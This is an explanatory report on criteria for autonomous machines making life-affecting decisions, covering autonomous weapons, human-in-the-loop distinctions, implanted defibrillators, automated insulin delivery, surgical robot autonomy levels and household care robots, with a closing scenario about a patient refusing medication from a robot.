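# When a robot may decide: criteria for machine decisions that affect human lives

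## What counts as a robot deciding about a human life?

Once someone activates it, an autonomous machine can select and carry out an action without further human input. Such machines work in hospitals, in homes, on public roads and in war, and some of their actions determine whether a person lives or dies. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives a general rule for these cases: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted the 2021 text, and they apply it voluntarily. Yet implanted defibrillators make such decisions every day. The device monitors its wearer's heartbeat and, when it detects a deadly rhythm, shocks the heart without human approval.

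The rule leaves some room for the defibrillator, since "as a rule" admits exceptions. In the same paragraph, UNESCO grants that people may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it works better, as long as the choice remains theirs. In an earlier, stricter paragraph, UNESCO says that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

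How strict the rule is depends on when a human must decide. If it is enough that a doctor and patient agreed to implant a defibrillator, the rule allows the device. But it then also allows a weapon that picks its own target an hour after a commander launched it, so it forbids very little. If a human must decide each case as it arises, the rule forbids the defibrillator, because the wearer would often be dead before a doctor could answer.

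A defibrillator may not count as AI. UNESCO declines to give a single definition and covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which may well exclude a simple rhythm detector. But exempting the defibrillator for this reason would make the rule depend on the type of software, and software is probably not what people object to in a weapon that kills on its own. Some other difference between the two machines must justify treating them differently.

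### What a machine does when it decides

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons, describes robots as machines that sense and act according to their programming. Other writers add "think" between the two, by which they mean working through commands of the form "if this, then that". For this report, four steps are enough: the machine senses something, classifies it, selects an action and acts.

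In a defibrillator, electrodes pick up the heart's electrical activity, software classifies the rhythm as dangerous or harmless, and the device chooses whether to give a shock. If it does, a capacitor discharges. A driverless car classifies a shape at the kerb as a pedestrian about to step out, chooses to brake rather than swerve, and brakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes an equivalent process for weapons. Sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight or some other signal. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If the readings match the profile, the system carries out the strike.

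A machine can be autonomous at one step and dependent on people at another. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) illustrates this with a similar military scheme (observe, orient, decide, act) and two weapons. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, uses motion detectors to find targets by itself but does not fire by itself. Many precision-guided munitions travel and detonate on their own, but a person chooses the target. Target selection is the step that matters most here. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon.

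The ICRC prefers not to say that a machine "decides". It notes that some proponents of autonomous weapons use the word, but holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The legal purpose of this position is to prevent commanders from shifting their duties onto a device. Yet the ICRC also acknowledges that the user of such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. So a person makes the general choice to let the machine act in a whole class of cases, but no person makes the particular choice of this target at this moment. When we say that a machine "decides", we mean that it makes the particular choice, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. The word does not imply that the machine understands what death is, or that it has moral autonomy, the capacity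 to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

### Fixed triggers and learned policies

A machine can act on what it senses through a fixed trigger or a learned policy. A fixed trigger is a condition that an engineer wrote down or built in, such as the weight above which a mine explodes. A learned policy is a link between sensor readings and actions that a training process has fitted to many examples. Its designers may know how often it is right without being able to state the rule it follows.

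Firlej and Taeihagh report that many authors reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn and call simpler ones "automatic" or "automated", but add that no clear line divides these classes in practice. There is also a moral reason to include simpler machines in the debate, since anyone who activates a machine of either type commits in advance to actions against people they have not seen. A mine's rule is perfectly transparent, but whoever lays it does not know whether a soldier or a child will step on it. The ICRC accordingly counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It recalls that armed forces used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and that the consequences for civilians led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines.

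Learning adds another source of uncertainty. The ICRC regards using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing", and it is more concerned when the system can keep changing after the attack has begun. Not all learned policies can do this, because developers can freeze the software before anyone uses it. A learned policy that can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier is also safer in that respect than a pressure plate, which responds only to weight.

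Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends partly on what counts as one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to mines. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and classed automatic defences against incoming munitions as "precursors". The ICRC now describes the use of autonomous weapons in war as a reality and includes such defences among its examples. Technology advanced a long way between the two statements, but they differ partly because the two organisations classify these defences differently.

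### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about autonomy usually describe the human's part by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from sensing to acting.

A machine with a human in the loop acts only when a human has approved the action. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of certain guided missiles, which find their own way to a target that an operator has selected.

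With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can veto its actions. Close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that shoot down incoming missiles, commonly work this way, with an operator who can cancel or suspend firing.

When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in the action after the machine is activated. Examples are a buried mine and the defibrillator during a shock.

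The terms are clearer than the way institutions apply them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. The Congressional Research Service reserves the phrase "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons with the human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as out of the loop if human supervision is too limited to make a real difference, even if its manual provides for supervision. That approach seems right, because an operator with half a second to respond to a blinking light can make little use of a veto, but it leaves open how much supervision is enough.

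Official wording is also changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a response to the order in the legal and policy journal Just Security, argues that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that writers routinely conflate its sub-categories.

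### Four ways a machine's choice can bear on a life

The loop describes what the human does but not what the machine does to people. A mine and a defibrillator both leave the human out of the decision, yet almost nobody would judge them alike. A machine's choice can affect a person's life in at least four ways.

- It treats the person it acts on, for that person's own sake.
- It exposes people to risk as a side effect of doing something else.
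- It ranks people for help when there is not enough for everyone at once.
- It selects people to be harmed.

| Machine | What it selects | Main bearing on a life | Who may come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Whether and when to shock | Treats | The wearer |
| Care robot | When to lift, give a reminder or call for help | Treats, with some side-effect risk | The resident, sometimes a visitor |
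| Driverless car | Speed and path | Side-effect risk | Passengers and strangers on the road |
| Triage system | The order in which patients get care | Ranks | Patients low on the list |
| Autonomous weapon | The target and the moment of the strike | Selects people to be harmed, if it attacks people | People who match the profile, and anyone near them |

Real machines do not always fit one category. A care robot with two residents on the floor has to rank them. A driverless car that can no longer avoid a collision may have to "choose" between two people, which looks uncomfortably like selecting a victim. A useful check is whether the machine's task would go just as well if the person were not there. The car's task would go better on an empty street, whereas a weapon aimed at people would have no task without them.

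Many triage systems only make recommendations, and a nurse or doctor makes the final decision, so strictly speaking they are not autonomous. The ICRC excludes comparable military software, which helps people choose targets, from its definition for this reason. Such systems still belong in the discussion because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately (automation bias), and a recommendation that everyone follows has much the same effect as a decision.

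The weapon's row needs the most care. The ICRC reports that today's autonomous weapons typically attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. Shooting down a missile puts people at risk from debris, which is a side effect. But when a weapon sinks a warship, the crew's deaths are hardly an accident, even if the target profile describes only the hull. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly, and to restrict all others. One can accept that policy and still doubt that attacking a crewed warship is morally so different from targeting people directly.

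### Consent, rights and liability

Most accounts of when one may harm someone start from each person's right not to be harmed, which gives others a duty not to injure or kill that person. A machine cannot owe anyone a duty in the ordinary sense, so the duty must fall on the people who design, sell and activate it.

The right does not forbid every injury, because people can waive it by consent. Consent means permission from someone who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. A surgeon who cuts with the patient's consent does not wrong the patient, and the wearer of a defibrillator can likewise consent to its shocks, including the occasional mistaken one. A pedestrian has not consented to being injured by a passing car.

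Someone's own conduct can also take away their right not to be harmed in a particular way, which makes them liable to that harm. If a man attacks another with a knife, his victim may use force to stop him, and the attacker has no grounds for complaint. His liability is limited, so nobody may stab him once he has dropped the knife and surrendered. Liability in this sense is unrelated to paying damages, and it differs from the rule of distinction, the legal test in war that separates lawful from unlawful targets partly by whether a person is a combatant.

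Sometimes harming a person who has neither consented nor become liable to harm is the only way to prevent something much worse. Many philosophers hold that such an act infringes the person's right without violating it, and that somebody owes compensation.

These ideas apply differently to the four kinds of choice. Consent can usually justify treatment. Selecting people to be harmed has to be justified by their liability, or by the claim that it averts a far greater evil. Consent and liability can seldom justify side-effect risk, since strangers on the road have mostly done nothing to become liable and have not agreed to the risk. Its defenders need another justification, such as the number of deaths it prevents. For ranking, the main issue is fairness, because the patient at the bottom of the list goes without help but is not injured by the machine.

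Surveys and policies can show what people accept, but whether something is justified depends on whether the reasons for it are good. Firlej and Taeihagh compared US policy documents from 2012 to 2018 and found very different approaches to autonomous weapons and driverless cars. The Defense Department required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while the Transportation Department had stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver. By Firlej and Taeihagh's account, fear largely framed the public debate about weapons, and hope dominated the one about cars. There may be a sound reason for that contrast, for instance that weapons are meant to kill and cars are not, but habit or films may also have contributed to it. Public comfort with driverless cars, however widespread, also does not amount to consent from a cyclist whom one of them hits.

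## Why may some medical devices act without asking a doctor?

People with an implanted defibrillator have agreed in advance to years of decisions by a machine, unlike a cyclist hit by a driverless car. People with diabetes who let software run their insulin pump have made a similar choice, and so have patients whose surgeon lets a robot do part of the cutting. Consent may justify the use of all these machines. But they also share other features, such as a narrow task and an off switch, and it is not obvious how much each of these matters.

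### How a defibrillator decides

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small generator under the skin, usually with a lead that runs into the heart. Doctors offer it to people at high risk of two abnormal rhythms in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast to fill properly. In ventricular fibrillation, they only quiver, and the person passes out within seconds and dies within minutes unless something restores a normal rhythm.

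The device measures the time between heartbeats. Its settings include the rate above which a beat counts as fast and the number of fast beats needed before it responds. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial called ADVANCE III, which compared two values of the second setting in 1,902 patients. One group's devices responded once 18 of the last 24 beats were fast, and the other group's responded only after 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9, so the longer setting gave the heart a few more seconds to recover by itself. With the longer setting, mistaken shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, and patients did not faint or die more often.

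When the device detects a dangerous rhythm, it can try antitachycardia pacing before delivering a shock. This is a burst of weak pulses, slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm, that often breaks the electrical circuit sustaining a tachycardia. In PainFREE Rx II, a trial with 634 patients, pacing ended about 70% of fast ventricular tachycardias (188 to 250 beats a minute) without a shock. The device checks the rhythm after each attempt and can deliver a shock if the tachycardia continues. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action affects the next decision.

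### Mistaken shocks

*New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* explains that doctors classify a shock as appropriate if the device was responding to a fast ventricular rhythm that met its programmed criteria. An appropriate shock did not necessarily save the wearer's life, since some of these rhythms stop on their own. All other shocks are inappropriate. Their causes include a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers, a broken lead, and software that counts the electrical recovery after a beat as another beat. In children, hard exercise can sometimes cause one.

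How often this happens depends on the device, its settings and the wearer. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, a study of patients at one centre with a median follow-up of more than four years, one in eight patients received an appropriate shock, and inappropriate shocks were about a fifth as common. Other studies found considerably higher rates of inappropriate shocks. The review *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a trial in which about 15% of patients had one within five years. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that a newer type of ICD, whose lead lies outside the heart and blood vessels, gave 7.1% of its wearers an inappropriate shock in the first year. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study of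 young wearers, the figure was 22%. It dropped quickly after doctors lengthened the detection time and raised the detection threshold, eventually to between 230 and 250 beats a minute.

A shock is painful, and many patients find it traumatic. In the MADIT-II trial, patients who received an inappropriate shock had twice the risk of death of those who did not. Their existing illness probably explains part of that difference, because atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers, triggers inappropriate shocks and tends to accompany worse heart disease.

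MADIT-RIT, which randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different device settings, gives stronger evidence. Under conventional settings, 20% of patients received at least one inappropriate treatment, whether pacing or a shock. With either a higher rate threshold or a longer delay, about 4% did. The higher threshold also reduced patients' risk of dying at any given time to 45% of the risk under conventional settings. AbuBaha and colleagues conclude that patients benefited because the devices held back treatment, not because they reacted faster.

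Choosing the threshold at which a defibrillator delivers a shock means balancing the risk of shocking a harmless rhythm against the risk of missing a fatal one. This is an ordinary medical decision, which a doctor can explain to the patient, revise or get wrong.

### When the wearer is dying

An ICD senses the heart's rhythm but cannot detect what its wearer wants. Someone who accepted the device at 60 to avoid a sudden death may, at 80 and with advanced cancer, prefer a sudden death to a slow one. The device responds to a dangerous rhythm the same way at both ages. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes et al., 2026) calls this the paradox of the "automatic lifesaver".

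When dangerous rhythms keep returning and no longer respond to treatment, an ICD may deliver dozens of painful shocks that only prolong dying, according to *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU*. Dangerous rhythms are not rare at the end of life. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* cites a Swedish study in which researchers analysed devices removed from patients after death. In 35% of the patients, the device had recorded a ventricular tachycardia in the last hour of life.

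Doctors can prevent such shocks by switching off the device's treatment of fast heart rhythms. Vicent and colleagues report a broad ethical and legal consensus that doing so withdraws a treatment and is not intended to hasten death. They distinguish this from switching off pacing in a patient whose heart depends on it, which has quite different physical consequences.

Yet deactivation often comes late or not at all. *Shifting paradigms* found that 42% of patients over 18 years of practice had these treatments switched off before death. Of those patients, 41% had this done within the last month of life and 33% on the final day, mostly in hospital. The rate of deactivation rose by 5.2% a year between 2006 and 2014 and then levelled off. Some of the other patients may have died unexpectedly or wanted the protection to the end, so leaving the treatments on was not always a failure. But switching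 them off on the last day of life suggests that nobody had settled the matter while there was time to discuss it.

Vicent and colleagues recommend raising the subject early. They also want doctors to treat each replacement of the generator as a new decision, although many regard it as routine maintenance. Replacing a generator when its battery runs down gives doctor and patient a fixed date on which to discuss how the patient would like to die, and to renew or withdraw the original consent.

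### Automated insulin delivery

Software that controls an insulin pump makes smaller decisions than an ICD, but far more often. Too much insulin can lower a person's blood sugar until they lose consciousness or die, and too little leaves it dangerously high. In *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease*, Hansen and Langstrup (2024) followed three Danish users of do-it-yourself systems through nine interviews and photo diaries.

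In these systems, a sensor on the upper arm measures glucose through a small needle and sends the readings to the user's phone. An algorithm on the phone calculates how much insulin the user needs and signals the pump, usually on the stomach, to inject it. Later readings reflect the effect of that dose, and the algorithm adjusts the next dose accordingly. One user received about 300 readings a day, or roughly one every five minutes.

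No doctor could approve every dose an insulin pump gives, and the user could hardly do so while asleep. Hansen and Langstrup quote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, according to which human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Frequent small decisions have an advantage over one large shock, because the next dose can often make up for a slight error in the last. Too little insulin is easier to correct than too much, because the pump can add insulin but cannot remove what it has already injected.

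The loop also depends on the connections between its devices. In the set-ups that Hansen and Langstrup describe, one device often linked the sensor to the phone and another linked the phone to the pump, and the user had to keep them all close together. Users recharged and reconnected devices, compared the readings with how they felt, and adjusted the settings to their own bodies. Sometimes they had to anticipate what the algorithm would do next and step in. Hansen and Langstrup discuss earlier research that describes this as a shift from caring for the body to caring for the technology, although one of their own users said he spent much less time on his diabetes than before.

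Three people are too few to show how often such systems fail, but their experience complicates the idea of a human out of the loop. They took no part in most individual doses, yet they did more to keep the system working than many supervisors who formally hold a veto. They had also assembled it themselves from open-source code, and no health authority oversaw or had approved the combination their lives depended on.

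### Levels of autonomy in surgery

Most surgical robots are much less autonomous than implants. Researchers rate their autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. The descriptions in the table follow *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) and *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). The ratings of the examples come from the second paper.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
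|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything | Surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot moves instruments under the surgeon's continuous control | The da Vinci system, which copies the surgeon's hand movements |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
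| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out after the surgeon approves it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot operates almost independently, with minimal supervision | None in the review |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a human | None in the review |

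Lee and colleagues applied the scale to surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of the 49 they identified, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. The level 3 robots were the bone-milling machine, one that positions needles for prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants.

Khanna and colleagues observe that most of the more autonomous robots work on hard tissue or perform fairly simple manipulations. Bone is on the short list above because it stays where the scan showed it, whereas a bowel moves with every breath and changes shape when an instrument touches it. Surgeons also encounter scars from earlier operations and anatomy that nobody planned for, and they draw on practical knowledge that they would struggle to put into words.

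Officially, none of these robots has any autonomy. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. That description does not fit well with a machine that mills a thigh bone while the surgeon watches a monitor.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, go much further and argue that high autonomy is already routine. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. Lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises. Gumbs and colleagues place this at level 4, together with robotic bone milling. They write that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name".

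Part of this disagreement is about which devices to count. Lee and colleagues looked for surgical robots, and neither an eye laser nor an implant is obviously one. But the two papers also rate robotic bone milling differently, at level 3 in one and level 4 in the other. Khanna and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 3, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* rates most commercial systems at level 0, while Lee and colleagues would rate them at level 1.

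The scale invites such disputes because a single number covers who makes the plan, who carries it out, and how far the machine may depart from it. An eye laser does nearly all of the physical work but has almost no choice about what to do. An ICD works for years without a clinician, but it makes the same narrow kind of decision each time. At level 5, it has little in common with an imaginary robot at the same level that opens an abdomen and decides what to remove. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the levels do not fully capture risk, which depends on the procedure. A list of the choices left to a machine would be more informative than its level for judging whether it should be free to act.

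### A robot that learned to clip and cut

Robots with learned policies have more choices to make. In the best-known experiment, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot on part of a gallbladder removal. The robot used small clips to close off the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cut both, which surgeons do before they take the organ out. A complete operation also involves exposing the duct and artery, checking that they are the right ones, and freeing the gallbladder from the liver.

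The system learned by imitation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating a da Vinci robot on gallbladders from 34 pigs. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), adds that some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, which the operator then corrected so that the robot also learned to recover from errors.

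SRT-H consists of two models. Every three seconds, the upper model processes recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the operating field, and outputs an instruction in words. The instruction is either the next step of the task or a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". The lower model turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The upper model output the right next step 97% of the time, but the right type of correction only 70%. A wrong correction does not necessarily ruin the operation, presumably because another instruction follows three seconds later.

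Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on every one, and people intervened only to load new clips and exchange tools during pauses. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

Eight successes out of eight is an excellent result, but the sample is small. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still get through eight in a row about 6% of the time. Longer operations are harder because every step has to succeed. The training in recovery matters so much because a robot that could not recover from errors would complete only 84% of operations if each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time.

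More importantly, the organs were outside the body. They did not bleed or move with breathing, and there was no patient to harm if a clip slipped an hour later. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot could still operate, but the dye did not keep flowing as blood would from a torn artery.

### From dead tissue to live animals

Other teams have since moved to live animals. *The surgeon's third hand* (CUHK in Touch, Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2025) reports that an AI system held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in live animal trials. The robot in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* controlled the surgeon's camera throughout complete operations. The humanoid robots in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) removed gallbladders from two live pigs, but they showed less autonomy than SRT-H because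 a surgeon controlled them from a console.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A policy trained on the recordings then used two robot arms and an electric cutting instrument to operate on four other rabbits. The policy could switch on the current only after its request passed five checks, including that the instrument's jaw was closed.

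In three of the four rabbits, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety controller stopped the robot at the start because one arm was in an awkward position, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four survived the following week of observation.

The policy was only partly autonomous, and Yee and colleagues do not claim more. The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation had reached. Separate software was meant to recognise the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The team also found that training the policy on dead rabbits first made no difference to whether it passed its tests for live use, and concluded that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. This finding is a reason to be cautious about what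 SRT-H's perfect score implies for patients.

Nobody appears to have reported a trial in which a learned policy cut tissue in a living person. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* identifies no device at level 4 or 5 in clinical use, but it relies on Lee and colleagues' count, which depends on how they interpreted the scale.

### Testing the conditions

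The accepted devices serve the patient, who usually agreed to them beforehand. They have a narrow task, they have normally been tested before use, and someone can switch them off. With the implants, the patient could also die waiting for a doctor. Each of these conditions has exceptions, which help show how much it contributes to a device's acceptance.

Urgency is the least essential reason for letting a device act without asking a doctor. Laser eye surgery and hair transplants can wait, and the argument for using a machine there is precision. When seconds count, as with an implanted defibrillator, urgency explains why no doctor approves the shock, but it does not make the shock correct. In the MADIT-RIT trial, defibrillators that waited longer before acting made far fewer mistakes.

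A narrow task makes a machine easier to test, but it does not guarantee reliability. Yee and colleagues' phase software only had to distinguish four phases that always occur in the same order, yet a change of endoscope was enough to make it fail. The defibrillator benefits from measuring a signal very close to the danger itself, since a heart in fibrillation will kill the patient regardless of other circumstances. Its errors tend to occur when the signal does not match the danger, as when a child's heart races because the child is running. A landmine has one of the narrowest tasks of any machine, but its pressure plate measures nothing so close to a threat.

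Fewer devices meet the condition of testing than patients might expect. People who used do-it-yourself insulin systems at least knew that no regulator had approved their systems, and people may take risks with their own bodies that a manufacturer may not impose on them. Buyers of an approved product have no such warning. Only 19 of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review came with data from clinical tests, although these included all three at level 3. The FDA cleared 90% of the robots after their makers showed that each was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

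Tests can also measure the wrong thing. As Yee and colleagues retrained more of their policy's vision network, its predictions came closer to the surgeon's recorded movements, but the share of simulator runs in which it pushed dangerously hard rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who looked only at how well the predictions matched the surgeon's movements would have picked one of the least safe versions. Some faults emerge only in use. Doctors were already implanting defibrillators with conventional settings when the MADIT-RIT trial showed that a higher threshold kept more patients alive.

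An off switch helps only if someone can use it in time. In the fourth rabbit, the controller stopped the arm as intended. A dying person at home generally needs a clinician to deactivate an ICD, and the figures on last-day deactivation suggest that this help often comes late. Switching off a robot doesn't restore bone it has already milled away. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, raises a related difficulty with brain implants, where a patient may be able to turn off the device but not undo the surgery.

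Consent to an implant is unusual because the patient agrees to a rule that the device applies later, perhaps while the patient is unconscious. Richter offers one account of why this can be legitimate. He separates moral autonomy from two lower levels: operational autonomy, the ability to carry out actions, and strategic autonomy, the ability to weigh different ways of reaching a goal. A patient can delegate the operational and strategic parts to a device and keep the moral part. An ICD wearer, for example, chooses the goal of staying alive, and the device selects the means.

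For such consent to be informed, the wearer has to know roughly what the device will do, how often it will be wrong and how to withdraw consent. The device must also keep behaving as they agreed it would. Today's ICDs follow preset rules, but AbuBaha and colleagues discuss future versions that would adjust their own treatment policy by learning from its results. A patient who consented to one policy might then be treated under another. As a safeguard, they propose a fixed supervisory layer that blocks any action outside approved limits. The patient could consent to the limits instead of the policy, but that agreement would be vaguer, since two policies within the same limits could treat the same heartbeat differently. Brain implants raise a harder problem, because a device that changes its user's personality may also change their view of whether to keep it.

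Some patients never consented to the device that shocks them. Parents agree to an ICD on behalf of a young child, and the child receives any shocks it gives by mistake. A fully automatic defibrillator in a railway station may shock a collapsed stranger who cannot consent. Few people object to the lack of consent, because the shock is meant to benefit the patient and almost anyone in that position would want it.

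Consent can also justify using a machine that does not benefit the patient. Vicent and colleagues describe intensive care patients who have no prospect of recovery and whose organs will go to others. Doctors started the machines in the hope of saving these patients, but the machines may now help to preserve the organs. Unlike an ICD, these machines do not determine when they act. Vicent and colleagues consider this change of purpose acceptable if donation is voluntary, if it respects the patient's earlier wishes, and if doctors decide to withdraw treatment before they consider donation and independently of it.

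When a dying patient no longer wants shocks from an ICD, neither justification for them still holds, because the shocks do no good and the patient consented to them when they could still help. Leaving the device on is then wrong, even though it is as narrow, fast and well tested as when a surgeon implanted it.

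## What may a robot decide in someone's home?

A resident who agrees to have a household robot knows much less about what it will do than a patient who consents to an implanted defibrillator. The defibrillator responds to one signal in one person, while the robot may have to deal with laundry, a hot pan and a resident on the bathroom floor in the same morning. Nobody could list all the robot's possible choices in advance.

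### What the robot does and what a remote operator does

NEO, made by 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots that households can order. According to Merritt (2026), it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and runs for four hours on a charge. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy". For complex tasks that the robot has not learned, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee.

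According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee in these sessions sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head and steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The owner must approve each session, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. In one early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person steered NEO throughout, so the trial tested the robot's body and showed almost nothing about its software.

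While an employee steers the robot, the employee makes the decisions. But employees steer it only by appointment, so a resident who falls at three in the morning, when none is scheduled, depends on what the robot can do by itself.

The best recent measure of that comes from another company, Figure. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure's humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. It finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An otherwise comparable model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%. That is fast progress, but a robot that fails to finish its task in nearly half of trials is not ready to lift a frail person out of bed.

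Figure's robots also have the dexterity to handle medicine. The company's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that extracts individual pills, and The Decoder reports that it also dispensed 5 ml from a syringe. Neither task required the robot to work out whose medicine it was or whether that person had already taken a dose.

### Choices that can injure or kill

Most of the danger from a care robot comes from four tasks it might do: lifting someone, handling their medicine, calling for help and holding them back from a hazard.

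A lift can go wrong if the grip slips or the robot falls. NEO weighs 30 kg, and a robot on two legs stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) reports that experts from 17 countries are writing a separate safety standard for industrial robots that topple when they lose power, with publication planned for about May 2028. An off switch is a poor safeguard on such a machine, since pressing it during a lift could make the robot fall with the person it is holding.

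A robot that manages medicine can do harm by giving the wrong tablet, by giving the right one twice, or by failing to act. Calling for help involves the same trade-off as setting a defibrillator's threshold. If the robot calls an ambulance whenever someone kneels to look for a shoe, its owner will soon switch it off, but if it waits too long, someone with a broken hip may lie on the floor all night. Restraint is the least familiar of the four. A robot that grabs a resident's arm to keep her from a lit stove could break a brittle wrist, and if it has misjudged the danger, it will also have needlessly stopped her from cooking.

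Manufacturers can avoid some of these choices by barring robots from certain tasks. 1X doesn't let its NEO robot cook at first, and according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, NEO may not pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy. These bans don't prevent the harm a robot can cause by failing to act. If a robot can see that its owner has collapsed and does nothing, its designers chose that response in advance.

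### A refused tablet

Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone with a robot that brings her a pill every morning to keep her heart in rhythm. She has occasionally fainted without the pill. One morning she refuses it because it makes her feel sick, and she tells the robot not to let anyone know.

She has capacity, which in English law means that she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not by itself prove a lack of capacity. The robot could obey her, try to persuade her, alert her daughter or make her take the tablet.

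The robot should obey her by default. The tablet is meant for her benefit, she bears nearly all of the risk, and a competent adult may refuse treatment even when the refusal could kill her. Her request for secrecy covers only the tablet. If she faints that afternoon, the robot should call an ambulance, because she has not refused one. The robot also should not promise more secrecy than it can keep. If her family or the manufacturer can read its record of missed doses, she needs to know that before she confides in it.

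The robot can obey her and still try, within limits, to persuade her. It can remind her once that she has fainted without the tablet, ask why she doesn't want it, and offer to help her ask the doctor about another dose or drug, as a good nurse would. But a robot, unlike a nurse, never goes home, so it could raise the subject every ten minutes until she gives in. Such repetition, or a made-up claim about how upset her daughter will be, would wear her down rather than give her reasons.

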